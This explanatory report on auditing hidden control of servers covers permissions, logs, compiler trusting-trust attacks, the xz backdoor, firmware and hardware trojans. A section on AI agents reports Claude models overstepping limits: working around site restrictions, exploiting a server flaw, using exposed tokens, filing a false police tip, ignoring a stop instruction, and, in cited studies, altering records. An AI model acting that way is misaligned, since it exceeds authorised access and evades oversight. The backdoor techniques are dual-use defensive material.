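An audit begins with an inventory of everyone and everything that can change the system. Administrators are the shortest part of this list, which should cover both current and former staff and contractors. It should also include each service account, such as those used for deployment, backup and monitoring, and every key and access token, including copies left in old scripts. Vendors belong on the list too, including the hardware maker, the model supplier and any outside company that handles logins.

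Operators can easily leave recovery procedures out of the inventory because they rarely use them. Anyone who can reset an administrator's password can log in as that administrator, and anyone who can restore a backup can bring back old permissions and closed accounts. The inventory should also include the password for the server's baseboard management controller, because whoever has it can change the system too.

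The auditor then computes effective permissions by drawing an arrow from one principal to another wherever the first can act through the second by editing what it runs, resetting its password, reading its key or changing its group. The quickest way to find everything that can reach the server is to start there and follow the arrows backwards. A computer can search a diagram with 100,000 arrows almost instantly. Finding the arrows is harder, because a permission system will list who can edit a file but often not which accounts run it.

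Comparing the diagram with the logs can reveal mistakes in either the diagram or the permissions. If the logs contain an action for which the diagram has no path, either the auditor missed an arrow or somebody found a way around the permissions. If nobody has used a path for a year, it may be unnecessary, or it may be a dormant controller's way in. Either possibility is a reason to remove the access.

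Finally, the auditor asks for a named person responsible for each account, key and vendor connection. If no one claims an item, the company can disable it, wait to see what stops working, and then delete it. For a key, the company must set the server to stop accepting it, because deleting one copy leaves any others working. Staff join, leave and change jobs, so the company has to repeat all this regularly.

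### Approvals, expiry, emergencies and logs

When people need administrative access to do their work, the company can limit what one person can do alone and how long a stolen login works.

Two-person approval means that a change takes effect only after a second person agrees to it. In Snyder's terms, it aims to raise the number of conspirators needed from one to two. The approval has to apply to the exact content of the file, which a hash can identify. Otherwise, the first person could alter the file after the second has read it. The second approver must be a different person, not just a different account, and neither person should be able to turn the rule off alone. Two-person approval also fails if a tired colleague approves everything, which a permission diagram won't show.

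Short-lived credentials stop working after minutes or hours, and the holder must then prove their identity again. A thief who copies one has little time to use it, and a contractor's access ends even if nobody removes it. But anyone who controls the system that issues the credentials can make a new one whenever the last expires.

Companies also need an emergency account for when the normal login system fails and locks everyone out. This account bypasses approvals and expiry by design, which makes it an attractive target. A company might split its password between two safes, alert someone outside the administrators' team whenever anyone logs in with it, and change the password after each use.

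Logs need protection from the people whose actions they record. An administrator can usually edit any file on a server, including its log, so the server should immediately send each entry to a separate machine where its administrators have no account. The people who run the log machine should have no rights on the server. Each entry can also include the hash of the entry before it, so that if somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Somebody could hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, but the latest hash would then differ from a copy kept in a third place.

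This protects existing log entries, but the intruders at Vodafone Greece stopped the switches from creating entries. An auditor can sometimes detect missing entries by comparing the server's log with records from machines that the server's administrators do not run, such as network equipment or the login service.

### Storm-0558: valid access without an account

An account list reveals little when someone has stolen the means of issuing credentials, as a hacking group showed in 2023. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links it to the Chinese government. The group read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

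When someone logs in to an online mail service, the login system issues a token, a short signed message that identifies the user. The mail system checks the token's signature instead of asking for the password again. The group Storm-0558 had obtained one of the keys that Microsoft used to sign tokens, so it could write a token naming any user, and the mail system would treat the group as that user. It did not have to add an account, steal a password or change anyone's permissions, so a complete list of the State Department's accounts that week would have contained only genuine accounts.

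Two other failures made the key more powerful. Microsoft issued it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed the retirement. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let tokens signed with it open business and government mailboxes too. Together, these failures gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on the service. Short-lived tokens would not have stopped the group, because it could always sign new ones.

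ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* dates the intruders' first access to 15 May 2023. The State Department noticed it on 15 June, and alerts from a rule its security team had written followed the next day. The rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi", looked for unusual patterns in a log of who had opened which mailbox. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have passed for normal, but the team investigated anyway. Customers could see that log only if they paid for a premium licence, as the department had. Microsoft had not detected the intrusion on its own. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs to all customers at no extra charge.

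Microsoft at first assumed the group had used ordinary stolen logins, and took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how this could have happened. When the Board reported in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

A customer's audit could have listed Microsoft as a vendor able to open every mailbox, which would have been correct and useful, but it could not have listed Storm-0558. Comparison with logs is the only audit step with much chance of detecting a stolen signing key, and it works only after the thief has used the key.

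### AI agents as principals

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. If an agent can change the server, it belongs in the inventory like any other controller. It should have its own account, a named person responsible for it, and credentials that expire. Many engineers find it easier to let an agent use their own login, but then nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the engineer took an action.

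The diagram also needs arrows pointing to the agent. Anyone who can edit the agent's standing instructions or replace its weights can direct it. Text it reads while working, such as a web page or a customer's message, may also influence it. If an agent reads support tickets and can restart the server, anyone who can write a ticket may have a little administrative access. This resembles the contractor's build file, except that the agent will not reliably follow instructions in a ticket.

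The deployment account can do serious damage, but it only runs the commands it is given. An AI agent may look for routes that no one has listed. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some US government sites, during tests and internal use. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic described most of this as persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task works around the obstacle when it should stop. One model used a flaw in a university's server to run commands there. In two other cases, a model used access tokens that public websites had exposed to reach data that the agencies normally charge for.

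The token cases resemble Storm-0558 on a very small scale. The agencies' systems received valid tokens and responded, although no list of authorised users would have included Claude.

In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. In a separate test, the same model had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page. An auditor should therefore work out an agent's effective permissions from what its tools can do, because instructions may change how the agent behaves without removing its ability to change the system.

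The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* dates the tip to 18 July, and Anthropic found it on 28 September. The company therefore had a record of the action for 72 days before anyone noticed it. The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. According to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". A harsher White House statement referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government systems. The administration now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents.

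Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. It had already added a narrower control in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

AI agents are another reason to keep logs on a separate machine. Anthropic has published case studies of AI agents altering records and hiding a code change, and Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned agents, which pursue goals their operators did not intend, among the likely attackers of AI systems. An agent's account should therefore have no permission to edit or delete the record of what the agent did. If the agent can edit the instructions of a second agent that reviews its work, the second agent's account should not have that permission either.

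## Does checking the software rule out a hidden way in?

Checking the software can rule out a lot, but it can't rule out every hidden way in. An operator who has a program's source code can show that the program matches it, but someone still has to spot any backdoor in the source. Searching for a backdoor without the source is much less reliable. A permission audit can't replace checking the software, because a login built into a program, like the one in InterBase, doesn't appear in any list of accounts.

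Programmers write software as text called source code. A program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Reviewers prefer to read source code because binaries are much harder to follow. But reading the source is of little use if the binary contains something that the source does not.

### Thompson's compiler attack

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), to explain in three steps how an attack using a compiler can cause this problem.

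The first step is a program that prints its own source code. The program stores its text with a gap in it, then prints that text with a copy of the text in the gap. It needs the gap because a complete copy of its text would have to contain itself. Thompson pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

The second step depends on programmers often writing a compiler in the language it compiles, so that each version translates the next. Thompson's example was the symbol "\v", which stands for the vertical tab, character number 11 in the standard list. To add this symbol, a programmer first writes in the compiler's source that "\v" means 11, then compiles and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler already translates it to 11. Every later compiler binary still contains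 the number 11, even though the source no longer does.

In the third step, a backdoor replaces the number 11. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added code to accept a second password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have seen this, so he added another alteration that used the self-copying trick to put both alterations into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiled itself. He could then compile and install the altered version and delete both alterations from the source.

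The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but the login program still accepts the secret password. Recompiling everything doesn't help, because the altered compiler does the compiling. The three administrators of the example server could read every line of their operating system's source, compile it themselves and still end up with a backdoor. Thompson added that an attacker could use any program that handles other programs, or even the microcode inside a processor, where the alteration would be harder to find.

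### What happened when Thompson tried it

Thompson had built the attack more than eight years before his lecture in October 1983. In 2023 Russ Cox, who worked on the programming language Go, asked him for the code, and Thompson said that nobody had asked before. Cox published it with notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The files date from June 1975 and contain 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. The code compares each line of source that the compiler reads with a few target lines, such as the one where the login program encrypts the typed password. It adds the backdoor after that line. The compiler had an option to print the source at this stage, but the code did nothing when that option was on, so the backdoor never appeared in the printed source.

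Cox ran the attack on a simulated machine from the 1970s. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes long and the altered one 12,918. When Cox used the altered compiler to compile the compiler's clean source, it produced another altered compiler of 12,918 bytes. Cox then used it to rebuild the login program from clean source, and could log in as the administrator with the password "codenih".

In the 1970s Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the altered compiler. A mistake gave the attack away, as also happened later to the intruders at Vodafone Greece. The compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed this and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying stopped working, but Thompson recalls that they never found out what it was. A more careful attacker would have tested for this bug, which anyone can find by having the compiler compile itself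 twice and comparing the results.

Criminals have since attacked developers' tools on a much larger scale. In 2015 somebody persuaded app developers to use a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps. The security company FireEye estimated that the doctored copy had added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps.

### Diverse double-compiling

Thompson's attack works because the victim has only one compiler. In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a second one as a check, and Wheeler (2005) worked out the method in detail and tested it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

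Let A be the suspect compiler, S its published source code, and T an independent compiler. The check has three steps:

1. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B and A will usually look different, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But if S is A's source, B and A should behave identically, since both implement S, and so they should produce the same output from the same input. A produces A when it compiles S (Wheeler checks this beforehand), so B should too. The suspect compiler never runs during steps 1 and 2, so it cannot copy anything into C.

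Thompson's compiler would fail this test. The altered version reproduces itself exactly from clean source, so it would pass the preliminary check. But an independent compiler would lead to a clean C of 10,724 bytes in Cox's simulation, instead of 12,918. Many compiler projects already run a weaker test, in which the compiler compiles itself repeatedly until the result stops changing. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), points out that a malicious compiler can pass that test because every round starts from the same suspect binary.

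The method needs four things to be true:

- The suspect compiler's source must define a deterministic compiler, which gives the same output every time for the same input. A compiler that writes the current time into its output breaks this rule unless the tester fixes the clock.
- T must be able to compile S and must interpret it correctly.
- Any settings that affect the output must be the same as those that produced A.
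- T, the computer it runs on and the comparison tool must not contain hidden code that would alter the result in the same way as A's.

The last assumption is weaker than it sounds. T could be slow, out of date or even malicious, as long as any malicious code in it does not affect this test. Wheeler suggests choosing a T older than A, because an attacker could hardly have prepared T for a compiler that did not exist yet. The defender can also choose T after the attack, or write a new compiler. An attacker who wants to pass the check therefore has to corrupt every compiler that anybody might use for it.

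If C and A differ, either somebody has altered A or one of the assumptions is false. A false assumption may well have an innocent cause, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove an attack.

A match proves that A corresponds to S, but S itself may still be harmful. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which was found in 2016 to be quietly inserting calls that report usage data into the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would not normally detect that, because the compiler was doing what its makers had written it to do. A match also covers only one version. An attacker could put self-copying code into the source of version 2 and remove it from the source of version 3, leaving version 3 with clean source but a malicious binary. Wheeler therefore recommends repeating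 the check for every release.

The 2005 demonstration used a small C compiler called tcc. For the dissertation, Wheeler added a formal proof and tested both GCC, one of the most widely used compilers, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. Other programmers later applied the method to GNU Mes, a small compiler used as a starting point for building larger ones. They used three Linux distributions (complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel) with three versions of GCC and got identical results each time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because the three systems shared so many components.

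### Reproducible builds and release logs

Most operators download compiled software and trust that the publisher built it from the published source code. In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in 2020, intruders planted a program on the company's build system that swapped in an altered source file when the compiler started. Customers received an official release with a backdoor that was not in the company's stored source code.

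A reproducible build lets outsiders check whether a published program matches its source code. *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023) defines it as a build in which the same source code, build environment and instructions always produce bit-for-bit identical files. If an independent party builds the program and gets a different hash from the publisher's, something is wrong with one of the two builds. An intruder like the one at SolarWinds would also have to break into the outsider's build system to avoid detection.

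Getting a rebuilt binary to match the original takes extra work because details such as the time, the folder and the user's name often end up in a binary by accident, according to Cox. In Cox's own test, two copies of Thompson's altered compiler differed at first only because each contained the name of its source file. The method also detects nothing unless someone rebuilds the software. Cox wrote in 2023 that, even for open-source systems, "approximately no one" checks that the distributed binaries match the source.

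The Go project is an exception. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the project rebuilds its own tools every night as a check, and Andrew Ayer has independently verified over 2,672 builds of them, all of which matched. Programs that include C code are harder to reproduce because the result also depends on the C compiler on the machine that built them.

Go also keeps a public log, called the Checksum Database, of the hashes of published packages. If someone changes a package after publishing it, the new hash won't match the log. This makes it hard for a publisher to give most customers a clean file and send one target a different one under the same version number. But the log can't show whether the first file was clean, so if a publisher gives everyone the same backdoored package, every hash will match.

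These methods work best together. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2024) argue in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* that the methods can effectively eliminate tampering during the build if independent reviewers also continually review all of the source code. That much review is demanding for an operating system with millions of lines of code.

### Starting from a program small enough to read

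One weakness of an independent rebuild is that it needs a compiler and other tools, which both sides may have got from the same place. Bootstrapping means building a whole system from a small set of starting programs, called a seed. A smaller seed leaves less software that people have to take on trust.

NixOS, a Linux distribution, has traditionally used a seed of about twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler. Developers of another distribution, Guix, have reduced theirs to 357 bytes, short enough for a person to check by hand. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, outlines how a compiler can be built from such a small seed. The seed builds a very simple assembler (a program that turns basic instructions into machine code), which builds a better one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Each stage after the seed has source code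 that people can read.

Go uses a shorter chain. Its compiler is now written in Go, but anyone can start with version 1.4, which was written in C, use it to compile version 1.5, and continue from there. Cox argues that this leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in the binary, because the compiler never has to compile itself. But the chain begins with a C compiler, which needs its own check.

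The size of the seed matters because compilers aren't the only tools that can carry Thompson's attack. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) altered the NixOS seed's copy of *strip*, a small tool that removes unneeded information from finished programs. They left all the source code and build instructions unchanged. When the distribution built a new strip from clean source, the old one processed it and passed on the alteration.

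The researchers then built a complete graphical installer for NixOS. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line, 3,790 contained the added code, which printed a harmless message. The exception was Firefox, whose build doesn't use the `strip` tool. Every program still worked, and NixOS's own tests found nothing wrong.

Double-compiling would miss this attack if the tester replaced only the compiler, because the altered strip program would process both binaries and the comparison would find no difference. An independent rebuild from the same seed would reproduce the alteration exactly. Wheeler's 2005 paper proposes treating the compiler, its supporting tools and even the operating system as suspect and rebuilding all of them on a different system, which is far more work than replacing a compiler. A seed of a few hundred bytes removes the ready-made strip, but the finished system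 still runs on firmware and chips that nobody has checked in this way.

The attack is also hard to carry out because the attacker must first replace a program in the seed, and attackers have found easier routes.

### xz Utils: when the release differs from the public code

The 2024 backdoor in the compression tool xz Utils entered before the build began. Developers keep an open-source project in a repository, a public record of the code and every change to it. When they publish a new version, the hosting site GitHub automatically packages a copy of the repository. Many projects written in C also publish a release file that a maintainer assembles on their own computer. These files often differ from the repository for good reasons, such as the addition of ready-made manuals and set-up scripts. Many Linux distributions built xz from the maintainer's file.

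Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows how patiently the attacker worked. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement in October 2021 and, a month later, a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds. In 2022 several people, whose email addresses were probably fake, complained to the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, about slow progress and pressed for a new maintainer. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

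The backdoor was added in two parts in February 2024. Jia Tan put the hidden code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, some damaged and some intact. The script that extracted this code during the build was only in the release file. Someone who read the repository would have found unreadable test files, which are normal for a compression tool, and nothing that used them to build the program.

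The build then produced an altered compression library. On Debian, Fedora and some other distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly. The backdoor let anyone with the attacker's key run commands on the machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the new library and 0.3 seconds without it. The backdoor spent the extra time searching memory for the functions it needed to replace. Freund also remembered odd errors from a memory-checking tool. Other developers had seen those errors in early March, and Jia Tan had responded with a misleading fix and then a new version of the backdoor.

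Freund published the warning on 29 March, 34 days after the first backdoored release. By then the new versions of xz had reached mostly test editions of Linux distributions. The attacker had tried to prevent this kind of discovery. The script added the backdoor only when someone built a package for certain distributions, and the backdoor stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools.

Most of the checks described so far would not have helped. The release file had a valid signature, because Jia Tan was a genuine maintainer. The distributions' compilers had not been tampered with, so double-compiling them would have found nothing. As *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out, a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised release file, since everyone who rebuilds the program gets the same backdoor.

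One remedy is to build directly from the repository. Of the roughly 61 Debian packages examined in the same paper, all of which popular server programs depend on, only 10 used the copy that the hosting site had made automatically. Another remedy is to make the release file reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL has done, so anyone can confirm that it came from the public code.

Malka proposes building the program twice, once from the repository and once from the release file, and comparing the results. Extra manuals in the release file should not change the finished program, so any mismatch is worth investigating. This could have worked for xz, whose builds are reproducible, but probably only on a distribution that the script targeted. On other distributions the script would have added nothing, so the two programs might have matched.

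All three remedies make an attacker put the whole backdoor in the repository, where more people may see it, but a person or program still has to recognise it.

### Looking for backdoors in new code

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that compares each new version of a program with the previous one. Lily runs the new version for ten minutes on thousands of automatically generated inputs and records the program's requests to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or start another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and did not occur when the old version received the same input.

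For example, attackers once altered a release of the file server vsFTPd so that the user name ":)" opened a command line with full rights. Ordinary user names don't open a command line, and ":)" didn't open one in the previous version, so Lily would flag the input if it happened to generate it.

In tests on 13 open-source projects, Lily detected backdoors in individual changes 90 per cent of the time and in complete releases 83 per cent of the time. It raised false alarms on 0.2 per cent of safe changes and 4.3 per cent of safe releases. These are good results for a ten-minute test, but the sample had only 13 backdoored changes, some of them synthetic. Lily cannot detect a backdoor that was present before the first comparison, because both versions will behave the same way.

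A well-protected trigger is harder to find. Kokkonis and colleagues name three real attacks that Lily would probably have stopped, but xz is not one of them. The xz backdoor responded to the attacker's own key, which a random input would practically never contain.

### Programs without source code

Vendors of commercial software and firmware rarely publish the source code, so an operator usually has only the binary. Specialists use decompilers to turn its machine instructions back into something like source code, but the original names and structure are mostly lost. The work is slow and few people can do it, so many researchers hope AI models can take over some of it.

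In February 2026 the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a test of whether AI agents can find backdoors in binaries. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, 2026) added backdoors by hand to real open-source server software, including a web server, a network-address server and a remote-login server. They compiled the programs, removed the remaining names, and gave the agents the binaries along with two free decompilers, Ghidra and Radare2. In most of the 33 tasks, an agent had to decide whether the program had a backdoor and, if so, give the exact location of the function that contained it. Other tasks used clean programs or tested whether the agent could operate the tools.

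According to Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, these were the most notable results among 26 models:

| Model | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | not given in the summary table |
| GPT-5.2 Codex, highest effort | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, basic setting | 2% | close to 0% |

Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a higher score of 65 per cent, but that score also counts clean programs and tasks about operating tools. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4* (2026) shows that GPT-5.4 correctly cleared nearly all the clean programs, which is easy for a model that hardly ever reports a backdoor.

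False alarms matter because most software is clean. Suppose an operator checks 1,000 programs, one of which has a backdoor. A model with Gemini 3.1's scores would wrongly flag about 170 programs and have only an even chance of flagging the one with the backdoor. GPT-5.2 Codex found nearly as many backdoors with no false alarms, but the test contained so few clean programs that its real false-alarm rate could easily be several per cent. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001 per cent.

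In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 used a sensible shortcut to find a backdoor within five minutes. The researchers had altered a web server so that it would run any command sent in a certain undocumented part of a web request. Claude first searched the files for suspicious words and found nothing. It then listed the outside functions that each file used, saw that one library could run system commands, and traced that ability to the backdoor.

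Claude Opus 4.6 failed on what should have been an easier case. The researchers had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command sent to it in a made-up message field. The model found the right function and saw that it ran system commands, but concluded that this was probably normal because dnsmasq runs scripts for legitimate reasons. It never checked where the command came from. A human reviewer in a hurry could make the same mistake, and an attacker can make it more likely by putting a backdoor next to a legitimate feature that does something similar.

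The best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. In November, Quesma's ranking still contained no model released after about March, so newer models have no directly comparable score, but other work suggests that they read binaries much better. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) describes how the security company Intezer had AI agents rebuild the source code of three programs. One was a sample from TinyTurla-NG, a family of real backdoors. GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work, with help from Kimi K3, and the agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions with functions in the rebuilt version.

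In another experiment, according to ilsoftware.it's *Niente sorgenti né disassembler*, George Xenos and Sotiris Giannopoulos gave GPT-6.1 Sol the raw bytes of small programs, without a decompiler or any other tools. The model correctly identified a piece of Windows malware as a program that loads code from elsewhere, and it found a fault in a statistics tool that comes with the operating system FreeBSD. None of the programs was larger than 70 kilobytes, because raw bytes quickly fill the amount of text a model can take in at once. BinaryAudit's programs were up to several hundred times that size.

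Neither experiment tested whether a model can find an unknown backdoor in a large and otherwise ordinary program. Intezer's agents started with a file that researchers had already identified as malicious. Still, if an agent can accurately turn a binary into readable source, operators could review closed software the same way they review open software. Intezer advises software makers to scramble their code if they want to slow such agents down. An attacker can also scramble a backdoor, and Grabowski and colleagues made little effort to disguise theirs.

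## Can access be hidden in firmware or chips?

Yes, access can be hidden in both, although the evidence is stronger for firmware. Investigators have found malicious software in the firmware of real servers. Nobody has publicly shown a commercial chip that a factory secretly altered, but researchers have manufactured an altered chip to show that it works. Checking the operating system and its programs would not reveal either kind of tampering, because firmware and chips work beneath them.

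### Small computers inside the server

A server contains several places where code can run outside the operating system's control. The most important are these:

| | What it can read or change | Does it work while the main system is off? | How an owner can restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Power, screen, keyboard, start-up disk and firmware | Yes | Separate network, long random password, updates |
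| Intel Management Engine | Potentially main memory; on some business computers, also power and screen | Yes, if the machine is plugged in | Turn off remote management, install updates, and on some machines stop most of it after start-up |
| AMD Secure Processor | The start-up process, memory and some encryption keys | Generally no | Updates; there is no complete off setting |
| System management mode | Nearly all memory and devices | No | Updates, and settings that lock or confine its code |

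The BMC is the easiest of these to misuse because its purpose is remote control. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that it can restart the server, open a remote screen and keyboard, present a file to the server as a disk, and replace firmware. An intruder could therefore start the server from their own disk image and change any file on the real disk unless it is encrypted. Reinstalling the operating system would not remove an intruder who controls the BMC, as The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) points out.

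The title of that article refers to a flaw in IPMI, a common protocol for remote management whose current version dates from 2004. During login, the BMC sends a code computed from the account's password and values already known to whoever is logging in. An attacker can request one code, then try passwords on their own computer until one produces the same code. The BMC receives only one request, so an alarm for repeated failed logins doesn't go off. The security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs that anyone could reach from the internet, and two-thirds of them gave out such a code. Lava judged that about a third of the codes could be cracked with lists of common passwords or known formats for factory passwords.

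Even a unique factory password may be too weak. Supermicro's consist of ten capital letters, which allows about 141 trillion combinations. Help Net Security reports that eight graphics processors could try them all in about an hour. Each extra random letter multiplies the work by 26, so the same equipment would take about 35,000 years to try every 16-letter password.

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, HD Moore of the company runZero presented 123 flaws in BMCs and similar devices from eight vendors. Attackers can exploit some of these flaws without logging in, so a strong password doesn't stop them. Vendors document these devices, so they are not backdoors in the strict sense, although Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* quotes Moore calling them "a sanctioned backdoor".

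Owners can also expose a BMC without knowing it. In many servers the BMC and the main system share one network socket, and if the BMC's settings reset, it may get an address on whatever network the cable connects to. In SC Media's *IPMI bug in BMCs found after 22 years, exposes 24,000-plus servers*, Chris Jacob of the security company Securonix advises owners to find every BMC, identify who is responsible for it, put it on an isolated network, change its passwords and look for signs of earlier misuse. The NSA (2023) warned that organisations frequently overlook the defences of these devices.

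An infected BMC may also report false information about itself. iLOBleed is malware that runs in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 management controller. The Iranian security company Amnpardaz, which described it in 2021, found that it blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. An administrator who checked the version number through the controller would have seen the new one. It is safer to read the memory chip with a separate device and compare the hash with the vendor's, or to have another chip in the server sign a report of what loaded.

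### Intel's and AMD's built-in processors

Intel's Management Engine is a small processor with its own operating system, built into the chips that accompany or contain the main processor. On many business computers it runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets an administrator control the computer over the network even when it is switched off. Servers usually have a reduced version of the Management Engine and use the BMC for remote control.

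In 2017 researchers at the security company Embedi found that Intel's AMT would let in anyone who sent an empty reply to its password check. The program compared only as many characters as it received, so an empty reply always passed. The flaw had been in Intel's products for years and looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

An owner can turn off AMT but can't delete all of the Management Engine's firmware, because the computer needs part of it to start. In 2017, the security company Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that stops most of the engine once the computer has started. Intel confirmed that it had added the setting for manufacturers whose customers were evaluating a US government security programme. Some computer makers have since sold machines with the setting switched on.

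AMD's equivalent, the Secure Processor, is inside the main processor. It starts first, checks the firmware and then lets the main cores run. On server chips it also manages the keys that encrypt memory. Some circuit boards have offered a setting to disable it, but this cuts off only part of its communication with the rest of the system. No public evidence shows that Intel or AMD has used either processor for secret access. But both companies don't publish most of the code, so customers rely heavily on the companies' assurances and on outside researchers who analyze the firmware.

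System management mode is a state of the main processor, so it needs no extra chip. A special signal makes the processor pause the operating system, run code supplied by the firmware, and then return to the operating system. The operating system can't read the protected memory that holds this code. On older machines the code can usually change anything else in memory, but some newer computers limit which memory it can reach. Manufacturers use this mode for jobs such as handling overheating. Many Intel processors count these interruptions, so an administrator can see how often they happen but not what the code did.

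### Secret changes to a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, and no software update can remove it. Most companies that design chips pay another company to manufacture them, so someone at the factory or someone who intercepts the design files could make such a change.

In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that a trojan can be built into a chip without adding anything to the circuit. Chipmakers mix tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, into the silicon to control how each part of a transistor conducts. Changing the dopant in a few places can fix a signal permanently at 0 or 1 without moving any wires or transistors.

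The main example in "Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" is a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which programs use to make encryption keys. Changing four of the 32 transistors in each affected storage cell fixed the cell's value. The generator should produce numbers with 2¹²⁸ possibilities, too many for anyone to guess. After the change, someone who knew the fixed values had to try only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can do quickly.

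The altered generator's output still passed NIST's tests for randomness because the last step encrypts each number, which makes even predictable numbers look random. It also passed the generator's built-in self-test, which compares only a short checksum. In a second example, the researchers changed two gates (small circuits that perform logical operations) so that the chip's power use revealed a secret key. The chip still computed everything correctly, so no test of its answers could have detected the change. The researchers simulated both designs but did not manufacture either chip.

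Becker and colleagues thought that finding such dopant changes under a microscope would be impractical on a large chip. But in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed, on a chip made for the purpose, that an electron microscope can tell the dopants apart. This requires photographing a deeper layer, which can take up to 16 times as many images as photographing a metal layer.

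### The A2 trigger

A dopant change is hard to see, but it is usually active all the time, so a test might detect its effects. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues added a tiny circuit that a microscope could in principle reveal, but designed it so that ordinary testing would be very unlikely to trigger it.

Yang and colleagues manufactured a processor based on an open design called OR1200. The trigger they added measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, so about ten would fit side by side across a human hair. They report that their addition takes up less than 0.08 per cent of the chip's area. Based on its dimensions, the trigger alone covers about six millionths of the chip.

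The trigger collects a little electric charge each time a certain wire in the processor switches. In normal use, the wire rarely switches and the charge leaks away. A program written for the purpose can make the wire switch so often that the charge builds up, and the circuit then gives that program full rights over the processor. The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary test programs never set off the trigger. It also used so little power that the normal variation in power use between instructions would hide it.

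The attacker needs some way to run a program on the chip. This is a real obstacle on a server that only three administrators use, but any customer of a cloud server could do it.

The OR1200 is much simpler than a modern server processor. Yang and colleagues expected the same attack to be easier to hide in a larger chip, because it has more wires to choose from, but perhaps harder to control. They doubted that inspection or testing would find the attack and suggested monitoring the processor for forbidden behaviour while it runs.

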